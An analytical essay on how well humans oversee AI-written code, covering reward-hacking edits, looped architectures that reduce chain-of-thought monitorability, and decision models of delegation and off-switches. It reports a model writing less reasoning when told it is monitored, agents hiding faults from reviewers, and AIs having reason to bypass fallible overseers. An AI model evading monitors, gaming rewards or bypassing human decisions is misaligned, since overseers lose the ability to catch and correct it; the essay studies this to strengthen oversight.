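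In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that coding agents can make code review better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises its reviews. They based this theory on articles and Reddit threads by software practitioners, which they sorted using language models. The theory still needs testing, because they studied what people wrote about review and did not verify what those people did. They also analysed data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but could not establish whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones. The result reversed depending on whether they counted the person who had set the agent to work as a reviewer.

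This evidence suggests that an expert who knows the surrounding code can usefully judge much of what agents write today, though it doesn't measure how many faults experts catch. It also fits with Anthropic's staff finding Claude's code about as good as their own.

The Microsoft reviewers knew their files because they had written and maintained them. An engineer who has spent a year approving an agent's changes may officially own the same files but know them much less well.

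### Small changes that add up

A series of sensible approvals can produce a system that nobody would have approved as a whole. In the coding model example, suppose the first edit had added only 0.06 for raising no exception. Honest code would earn 0.43 and suppressing code 0.41, so a reviewer who worked through the numbers would be right to approve the edit. Months later, another agent proposes a bonus of 0.06 for leaving the error log empty. Suppressing code always leaves it empty, while honest code does so only when it raises no exception. With both bonuses, honest code earns 0.46 and suppressing code 0.47.

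The new bonus is no bigger than the one that caused no problems, so the second reviewer has some reason to think it is safe. She would find the problem if she recalculated the whole reward, but the diff draws her attention to the new part. OpenAI suspected a similar combined effect in 2025, when several changes that had each looked beneficial went into an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

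Checking every combination of changes soon becomes impossible as their number grows. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and 800 changes, roughly the size of Claude's batch of fixes at Anthropic, form 319,600. The vast majority of these pairs won't interact, but someone has to know the system well enough to guess which ones will.

Code review used to help developers understand code they hadn't written. All but one of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees said they reviewed code partly to learn or to pass on knowledge. One manager hoped that reviews would train "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. If reviewers skim what agents write, they learn less from each review, the code becomes less familiar, and the next change is harder to judge. Some practitioners call the growing gap between the code a team has and the code its members understand "comprehension debt". Agarwal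 and colleagues include it in their theory, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly it is building up inside AI companies.

No single person understands all of a large human-written system either, but each part has usually had an author who understood it and who may still work there. A team can build something that no individual understands as long as its members understand it between them. When agents write most of the code and people only skim it, there may be parts that nobody on the team has ever understood.

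### A new architecture and what it hides

An edit to a network's architecture can be as short as the edit to the reward. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token (roughly a word or part of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times. If the code already supports looping, an agent could change the number of loops from 2 to 20 by typing one extra character.

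An expert reading that diff can work out how much more calculation each token will need and which parts of the network can pass information to which others. She cannot tell how good the trained model will be or what it will use the extra calculation for. There may be a strong commercial reason to approve the design. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that studies have found looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

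The loops can also affect how well people can oversee the model later. Before answering a hard question, current models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which developers can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text is informative. In an ordinary transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers, so to use a result from a late layer in an earlier one, the model has to write a token and read it back. Any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, and people can usually understand that text because models first learn from human writing.

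The paper cautions that a model might write down harmless reasoning and leave out the incriminating part, and that some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning. But models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward, and a reviewer would be lucky to discover that from the code alone.

A looped transformer can take more steps before it has to write anything. Researchers call the longest chain of calculation that bypasses readable text the model's opaque serial depth, a measure introduced by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) offers a version that a reviewer can calculate before training starts. For a standard transformer it is roughly

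layers × (4 log₂ *h* + log₂ *n* + 17),

where *h* is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, *n* is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms round up. With 60 layers, *h* = 4,096 and *n* = 131,072, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Looping multiplies the depth by the number of loops, so running the whole stack twice gives 9,840 and running it 20 times gives 98,400. Redwood Research found no open-source model with a readable chain of thought above 17,000. A reviewer who knows this can see that two loops keep the model within the familiar range and that 20 take it far outside.

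Calculating a model's opaque depth requires deciding which intermediate results count as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and refines them over repeated passes. They estimated its opaque depth at up to 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people cannot read the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can. The architecture alone is not enough to determine which figure applies. Ordinary training can also make a model's text harder to interpret without changing its opaque depth.

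OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, shows why researchers worry about this. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought. Astra could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. In one evaluation, telling it that a monitor was present could lead it to write much less. Two days before the release, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that Astra used looping. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this. Pachocki, one of the paper's 2025 signatories, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

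It isn't clear how much of the decline is due to the architecture. In one set of tests, Astra succeeded in altering its written reasoning on request 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026). OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause this improvement. That statement does not cover the whole decline, and Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly to it. More reassuringly, OpenAI reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for hard tasks inside innocent-looking text.

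Losing readable reasoning would make code harder to review too. OpenAI says a monitor that sees only a model's actions can catch many highly destructive ones, but may be unable to tell an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance. Someone reading an agent's diff is in much the same position. If the agent that wrote the exception bonus had reasoned in text, a reviewer could look there for signs that it expected the model to start hiding errors, but she might find nothing to read if it had reasoned inside a loop.

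Whoever approves an architecture therefore also decides what evidence later reviewers will have. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with a design that lacks a readable chain of thought, and explain the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. To apply this to the loop edit, the reviewer would ask for the opaque depth before and after the change, and for a test of how much the trained model can do without a written chain of thought.

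## How well people catch faults in automated work

Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before coding agents existed, mostly with pilots, radar operators and doctors in mind. In their experiments they know where the faults are, so they can measure the detection rate, which is the share of faults that people catch. Companies rarely know this rate for their own code review because they have no list of the faults that reviewers missed.

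People miss faults because they trust the machine too much, lose attention, stop expecting to find anything, or have too much to check. A company can fix one of these problems and still have the others. For example, a well-rested reviewer may still believe a misleading test result or run out of time.

### Automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do several jobs at once in a simulated flying task, including watching a set of gauges. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

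On a few occasions the aid gave no alert when it should have. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them contradicted it. Psychologists call missing an event an error of omission and following a wrong recommendation an error of commission.

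A code reviewer can make both kinds of error. If an automated reviewer raises no concern about a reward change, she may not look for one herself. If the tests pass, she may approve a line she would otherwise have recognised as wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

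The students' results show why a company can't assume that a human and a machine check independently. They don't show that people do better without automated checks, because they cover only the moments when the aid failed. Suppose an automated reviewer misses 10% of faults, and a person always acts on the ones it reports. If the person caught 97% of the rest, only 0.3% of all faults would get through. If she caught 59% of them, as the students with the aid did, 4.1% would get through, which is more than the 3% she would have missed working alone. With a tool that missed only 5%, about 2% would get through, which is fewer than she would have missed alone. The rates for code are probably different, but the same reasoning applies.

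In their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain automation bias largely by attention. People with several things to do stop checking the one that a machine seems to handle well, and most of the time this does no harm. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Neither practice nor instructions to check the machine prevented it. Letting trainees experience the automation failing helped more, because they checked it more afterwards, although some still followed bad advice.

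Experts can recognise more faults than beginners when they look for them, but they may be just as likely not to look. In studies of automation, some participants looked at information that contradicted the machine and followed the machine anyway. A record that a reviewer opened every file is therefore weak evidence that she noticed what was in them.

### Loss of vigilance

People also miss things when there is no machine to trust. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators overlooked signals late in their shifts. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and to press a key whenever it made a double step. The task was easy but too dull to hold their attention. *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that they missed about 16% of the double steps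 in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

Reading code is less monotonous than this, and reviewers can stop when they are tired. Supervising an agent while it works is a closer parallel. Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or edit a file, and a long task can produce many requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to the requests but keep approving them.

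Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of its permission prompts. It published the figure while introducing a feature that lets software make many of these decisions instead. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people review the requests carefully, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 93% if that share were harmless. To judge how well people review them, we would need to know what share of the harmful requests they approve.

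Changes in a person's behaviour over time are more informative, though still ambiguous. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which reviewers of agent-written pull requests approved more and commented less as time went on. The reviewers may have grown careless, or they may have learnt, correctly, that the agents' work was usually good.

Careless approvals may also affect later models, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the results of poor oversight. If a company treated every approval as a sign of good work, its next agent could learn to repeat actions that nobody had considered.

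### Rare faults

People get worse at finding faults when they seldom find one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool, a task meant to resemble airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. As tools became rarer, the volunteers gave up sooner on images where they had found nothing.

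In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 showing none into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, where cancer is rare, over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too, since only mistakes in the clinic have real consequences. But the radiologists were clearly able to see many of the cancers that they or their colleagues had missed.

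As agents write better code, faults become rarer, and reviewers may miss a larger share of them. The table applies the miss rates from the luggage experiment to 1,000 changes as an illustration.

| Changes with a fault | Share missed | Faults caught | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

Fewer faults get through as the code improves, so the company is better off overall. But the improvement comes from the agent, and the reviewer catches a smaller share of the faults than before. The company now pays for 1,000 reviews to catch seven of the ten faults. It may reasonably decide that this is not worth the cost if the faults are ordinary bugs. The decision is harder if one of them could give a future model a reason to avoid being switched off.

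Searching a picture for a tool differs from reasoning about a program, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with code to learn how large the effect is there. If the effect carries over, airport security offers a possible remedy. Software there adds fictitious weapons to some X-ray images, so screeners see more apparent threats and their managers learn how many they catch. A software company could similarly plant faults in code under review, provided that it removed them before merging the code.

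### Volume

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at an unnamed software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The company reached this target in the tenth month. By the end of the study period, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

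The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which human reviewers wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without a comment stayed at around half.

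Reviewers at this company commented on more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. If these shares are applied to those totals, the number with a commented human review rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Reviewers gave AI-written changes no less scrutiny than other changes. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the target was announced, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The pressure seems to have reduced scrutiny of all the company's changes.

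The obvious measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature there. The lost human reviews may not have been catching much, or automated review may have replaced them well enough. These measures miss many defects and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain, so He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

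Code that trains a model calls for more caution. Engineers undo a change when somebody notices a problem, and customers complain quickly when a web page stops loading. But the exception bonus in the earlier example would have raised the model's average reward, so a team watching that number would have had no reason to undo the change.

### Review on GitHub

Bodkin and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in 2,135 public GitHub repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. These repositories had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter. The study compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. It identified AI-written changes by the traces that some tools leave, such as a standard line in the description of a change. By the end, 17% of pull requests had such traces. This is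 a minimum, because many tools leave none, so some of the changes counted as "non-AI" were probably AI-written.

In June 2026, a human other than the author reviewed 71.2% of merged pull requests with traces of AI, compared with 78.8% of the others. These percentages count each pull request once, so a few very busy projects can dominate them. When Bodkin and colleagues averaged across projects instead, giving more weight to those with more active core contributors, the June figures were 78.1% and 78.2%. The difference in the first pair of figures therefore probably reflects some high-volume projects that use a lot of AI and review relatively little, rather than a general habit of merging AI-written code without review.

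Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Other people reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but about 20% in June 2026. Part of the fall came from new projects entering the data. Among projects active throughout the study, other people reviewed about 44% of the accounts' changes in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts for their volume and did not check how much of their code AI had written.

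In early 2024, human reviewers left about 4 comments per 1,000 lines they reviewed. By June 2026, this had fallen to 1.82 for changes without traces of AI and 1.44 for changes with them. Bodkin and colleagues think the decline suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

Among changes without traces of AI, roughly two-thirds of the decline in human comments per line comes from the changes getting longer, and the other third comes from people commenting less on each one. The study's monthly totals imply that the average reviewed change in this group grew from about 366 lines to about 603, or by 65%, while the average number of human comments on each one fell from about 1.45 to 1.10, or by 24%. Changes with traces of AI received about 1.11 comments each in June, almost the same as the others, but were longer still, at about 772 lines.

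Even the 24% fall may overstate the loss of attention. Automated reviewers may now make the small remarks about style that people used to make, and a person can read a change carefully without commenting. The line counts also include program-generated files that nobody expects a reviewer to read. Still, a fault can be on any line, and these figures show no sign that reviewers scrutinised changes more as the changes grew.

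Another analysis of GitHub, by Agarwal and colleagues, was more encouraging. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026. However, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Knowing what she asked for helps that developer review the change, but she may also be the person most eager to see it merged.

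Both analyses use public code. AI companies may review their private training code more, because mistakes in it do more damage, or less, because they are in a greater hurry.

### What reviewers report, and tests with known faults

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each of them matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if some uncertainty remained at the end of a review, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

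*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper based on the same survey, found that few practitioners would reject a change merely because AI wrote it. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a clear reason for the change, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it merged.

The survey recorded what practitioners believe they do, and nobody checked their answers against their actual reviews. They may sincerely intend to block changes they are unsure about, then approve them when they are busy. Approvals without comment rose sharply at the company with the productivity target. That doesn't contradict the survey, since the people were different, but it is a reason not to take the answers at face value.

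In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all of the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, varying which ones between participants. People looked at a passage for longer when it had the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly.

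This is some evidence against the idea that people relax when they know AI wrote the code, but it doesn't show whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. Earlier research on automation showed that people can look straight at the evidence of a fault and still miss it.

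Singh and others (2026), as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, ran the experiment closest to the question a company would want answered. They asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed code revisions, some of which were incorrect. They varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

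That result matters more for AI-written changes than any difference in trust. Complexity led reviewers to let more faults through, rather than to become more cautious and refuse changes they found hard to follow. The experiment used single revisions rather than whole pull requests, and real reviewers can run the code or ask a colleague, so its results may not carry over exactly.

Faults are hard to catch even when reviewers know to look for them and a human wrote the code. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws. None found all seven known flaws, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how readily they reported flaws.

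### Experts who rejected AI-written research

People can judge AI work well in some circumstances. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and access to the specialised chips that AI experiments need. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would submissions to a leading AI conference.

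The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their judgement. The agents had done all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, so the work was not obviously broken, but its reasoning was weak. One agent tested a few ways of using a model's internal signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

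These reviewers had several advantages over an engineer with a queue of pull requests. They had spent months on the same question, had their own answer to compare with the agent's, and could spend days on the review. They knew that an AI had written the paper, and no colleague was waiting for them to approve it. They also did not have to look for rare faults, because both papers they saw were bad.

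Ordinary expert review is much less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, the conference the original papers were submitted to, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept or reject about a quarter of them.

The rejections do not prove that the experts could tell good AI research from bad. Neither agent produced a good paper, so the study could not test whether the reviewers would have accepted one. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question, or marked the papers down because an AI wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results, whereas an agent trying to get a harmful change approved would presumably do more to hide the weaknesses in its work.

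Even so, a company could copy some of these conditions. It could give an important change to someone who has worked on the same problem, allow her several days, and make it easy for her to refuse, but it could not do this for hundreds of changes a week. Such people may also become harder to find, since the two papers' authors gained their knowledge by doing the research that companies now want to give to agents.

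### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If people are unreliable overseers, requiring their approval might do more harm than having no rule. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. He argues from the evidence that people cannot do what most of these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

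Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it.

AI companies could use human approval in the same way. A company might tell regulators that a person approved every change to its training code, and this might reassure regulators who would otherwise have asked for better tests or slower work. If the approvals caught almost nothing, that reassurance would make the public less safe.

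The best reply to Green accepts most of the evidence but disputes the conclusion Green draws from it. Reviewers' performance depends partly on things a company controls, such as how many changes each person must review and how long they have. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, recommend designing agents around the needs of the people who supervise them. Their suggestions include building in pauses at important decisions, rotating staff before their attention fades, and training people to recognise their own fatigue. They offer these as proposals, and older research on automation gives reason to expect that such measures would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

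Defenders of human approval can also argue that it has other uses, since a reviewer who misses most subtle faults may still be able to refuse a change. This argument holds only if the company is honest about what approval means and does not cite it as evidence that the change is safe.

Who is right then depends on what a company would do if it could not point to a human approver. Green is right that the approval does harm if the company would instead test its changes more thoroughly, but even a weak reviewer is an improvement if it would merge the same changes with no one able to object. Green's burden of proof is useful in both cases. To meet it, a company would have to plant faults and count how many its reviewers caught, not just report how many changes they reviewed or how many comments they wrote.

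## Why a less informed reviewer tends to agree

Bias and tiredness explain many careless approvals, but even an alert, unbiased reviewer may have good reason to approve changes she doesn't understand. If the agent is usually right and her doubts are usually wrong, it makes sense for her to agree with it. A few simple models make this precise and show when agreeing no longer makes sense.

### When a doubt is worth acting on

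Suppose 2% of an agent's changes are faulty, and a reviewer objects to 30% of the faulty ones and, by mistake, to 5% of the good ones. Measured detection rates vary widely, so these numbers are only an illustration. Out of 1,000 changes, she stops 6 of the 20 faulty ones and approves the other 14. She also stops 49 of the 980 good ones and approves the other 931. About 1.5% of the changes she approves are therefore faulty, compared with 2% without review.

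In general, let *p* be the share of all changes that are faulty, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of good changes that she wrongly rejects. Then

faulty share of approved changes = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose 2% of AI-written changes are faulty and a reviewer rejects 5% of the good ones. If she caught 90% of the faulty changes, about 0.2% of the changes she approved would be faulty. If she caught only 5%, that share would stay at 2%, because she would be rejecting good and faulty changes equally often. Her approval would then be no evidence that a change was sound, even though she rejected 50 changes in every thousand.

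With a detection rate of 30%, she objects to 55 changes and is right about 6 of them, or 11%. Blocking all 55 spares the company 6 faults but loses it 49 good changes, which is worthwhile only if a faulty change does more than about 8 times as much harm as a good one does good. She may therefore do better to override her doubts when the possible fault is a bug that somebody will notice and fix the next day. She should act on them when a reward change could teach the next model to resist interruption, even though her doubts are usually wrong.

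The same reasoning applies to the changes that raise no doubts. She approves 931 good ones and 14 faulty ones, but if a faulty change does more than about 67 times as much harm as a good one does good, she should refuse these too. Her judgement affects what she should do only when this ratio lies between the two thresholds.

| Detection rate | Faulty share of approved changes | Objections that are right | Block after an objection if a fault costs over | Block even without an objection if a fault costs over |
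|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 2% | 49 times the gain | 49 times the gain |
| 30% | 1.5% | 11% | 8 times the gain | 67 times the gain |
| 90% | 0.2% | 27% | 3 times the gain | 466 times the gain |

The reviewer's doubts become less useful as the agent improves. If only 0.2% of changes were faulty, and she still caught 30% of those while objecting to about 5% of the sound ones, about 1 objection in 84 would be right. Blocking changes she objected to would then be worthwhile only if the harm from a faulty change were more than 83 times the benefit of a sound one. This calculation doesn't account for people's tendency to miss more faults when faults are rare.

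These thresholds assume that she must either merge the change or drop it. If she could also consult a specialist, a doubt too weak to justify blocking the change could still justify a second look. Suppose a specialist could settle the question with effort worth a tenth of the gain from a good change. At the 30% detection rate and the original fault rate, calling the specialist after an objection would be worthwhile if the harm from a fault were at least 0.9 times that gain.

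The formula also treats all faults alike. A reviewer might catch 30% of faults overall but almost none of the serious ones. The company should then use the lower rate to decide how far to trust her on serious risks. An agent trying to get a harmful change approved would choose a kind of fault she tends to miss.

### Formal and real authority

A reviewer can usually catch more errors by working harder, so her detection rate depends partly on how much effort she thinks a change deserves. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the detection rate as rising quickly with the first bit of effort and then levelling off. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much an AI reviewer chose to check when it could compare another AI's draft with a company's financial statement, one line at a time. In almost every review, the AI reviewer checked either nothing or everything, and it switched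 between the two near the point where checking was worth its stated cost. That experiment is not evidence about people, but economists have long argued that people also check less when they expect to gain little from it.

The classic account, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A chief executive may have the right to reject any project a division proposes, yet approve nearly all of them because the division knows more.

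In their model, a principal has the final say over which project to carry out, and a subordinate makes recommendations. The projects all look alike beforehand. The best one is worth *B* to the principal, and at least one is bad enough that she would not pick at random. The subordinate finds out what every project is worth with probability *e*. The principal finds out with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that rises more and more steeply as *E* increases.

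If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. She approves it, because α*B* is better than nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

A little more investigation makes her slightly more likely to get *B*, but she gives up the α*eB* that she could have expected by relying on the subordinate. She should investigate until the extra cost equals the difference:

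*g*′(*E*) = *B*(1 − α*e*).

Suppose the cost of effort is *BE*²/2, so the principal's best choice is *E* = 1 − α*e*, and let α be 0.9. If the subordinate is informed half the time, the principal's effort is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. If a more capable subordinate is informed 95% of the time, the principal's effort falls to 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. The share of decisions in which she simply approves his recommendation rises from about 23% to 81%, though she keeps all her formal authority.

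Her expected payoff also rises, from 0.60*B* to 0.87*B*. It would be only 0.78*B* if she kept her effort at 0.55 with the more capable subordinate. If a company asks its reviewers to check a very good coding agent as closely as they checked a mediocre one, that effort looks wasteful on the evidence they have.

The principal's effort on each subordinate falls further when she has more of them to supervise. If she has ten equally capable subordinates and the cost depends on her total effort, her effort on each one falls to 0.0145. Aghion and Tirole see some benefit in this overload, because subordinates put less work into finding good projects when they expect her to overrule them. A coding agent probably doesn't need that encouragement, so a company has less to gain from overloading its reviewers. Aghion and Tirole also find that the principal investigates urgent decisions less thoroughly,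 and that she approves without checking if she trusts her subordinate enough.

The principal may also gain less from a good decision than her company does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. In the equation, this makes *B* smaller while the effort of checking stays the same.

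One response is to make the AI less reliable so that people keep paying attention. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, find that an organisation may invest less in an AI's reliability when it wants to motivate a person to learn about the options. In the example above, going back to the less capable subordinate would restore the principal's effort but cut her payoff by nearly a third. A company would accept that loss only if it had some other reason to value her attention, such as doubts about whether the AI shares its aims.

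### If the reviewer has misjudged the agent

This model assumes that the principal knows α. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticises economic models of delegation for this kind of assumption, which it calls "unrealistic for AI systems". Suppose she believes that α is 0.9 when it is really 0.2, and the subordinate is informed 95% of the time. She should choose an effort of 0.81 but chooses 0.145, which reduces her payoff from 0.52*B* to 0.30*B*.

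Experience might correct the reviewer, but slowly. She investigates successfully in only about one case in seven, so she rarely sees what she would have chosen instead. She could also learn from the results of bad projects if they showed up quickly, but the effects of a training change may take months to appear, and other changes may hide them.

Approving without checking is worse for the principal if the subordinate's favourite project can do real harm. Suppose it is also her favourite 90% of the time and otherwise causes her a loss. Approving it without checking benefits her on average only if the loss is less than nine times *B*. Aghion and Tirole's result that an uninformed principal approves depends on the recommended project being no worse for her than doing nothing. They note that if the project could be worse than that, she can still use her authority by refusing until the subordinate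 has shown her which project would harm her. This requires what they call hard information, which she can verify without effort once he gives it to her. A reviewer who cannot follow the evidence cannot verify it, so she can treat it only as a suggestion.

The subordinate also has to be honest about what he knows. In the model, he admits when he has learnt nothing, because a random project might be terrible for him too. A coding agent trained to finish its tasks may have no equivalent reason to say that it doesn't know. The reviewer would then overestimate *e* and check less than she should.

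Even an honest subordinate may not help her check his work. Let β be the share of his greatest possible benefit that he gets when she chooses her favourite project. He gains from making her investigation easier only if β is greater than *e*, the probability that he is informed. Suppose two subordinates' interests match hers equally well, with β at 0.9. One who is informed half the time wants her to understand more, while one who is informed 95% of the time does better if she stays uninformed and approves what he suggests.

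A coding agent may or may not have anything like a private benefit, but training might lead it to favour changes likely to win approval, which would have a similar effect. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI can gain real authority just by choosing which options managers see and how it frames the trade-offs, even while the managers keep formal sign-off.

### When an AI gains by letting people decide

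AI safety researchers have studied the decision from the AI's side, asking when it would let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action without being certain of its value to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Its only aim is to do what is best for the human.

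Suppose an AI estimates that a change has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it acts, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the human knows what the change is worth to her, she allows it when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the expected value is 8. The AI does better by its own aims if it lets her decide.

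Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her, even if it is highly confident, although it then has less to gain. An AI that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that she will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass her.

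Human error weakens the argument for uncertain AIs as well. In the example, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the change is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − ε) − 4ε, or 8 − 12ε, which is more than 4 only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, even if the car's judgement is imperfect.

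They also derive a more general result. Suppose that the AI's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that she overrides the AI's best guess. The AI gains more from waiting if it is less certain and her decision depends more on how good the action is. It loses if she would often override a confident guess for no good reason.

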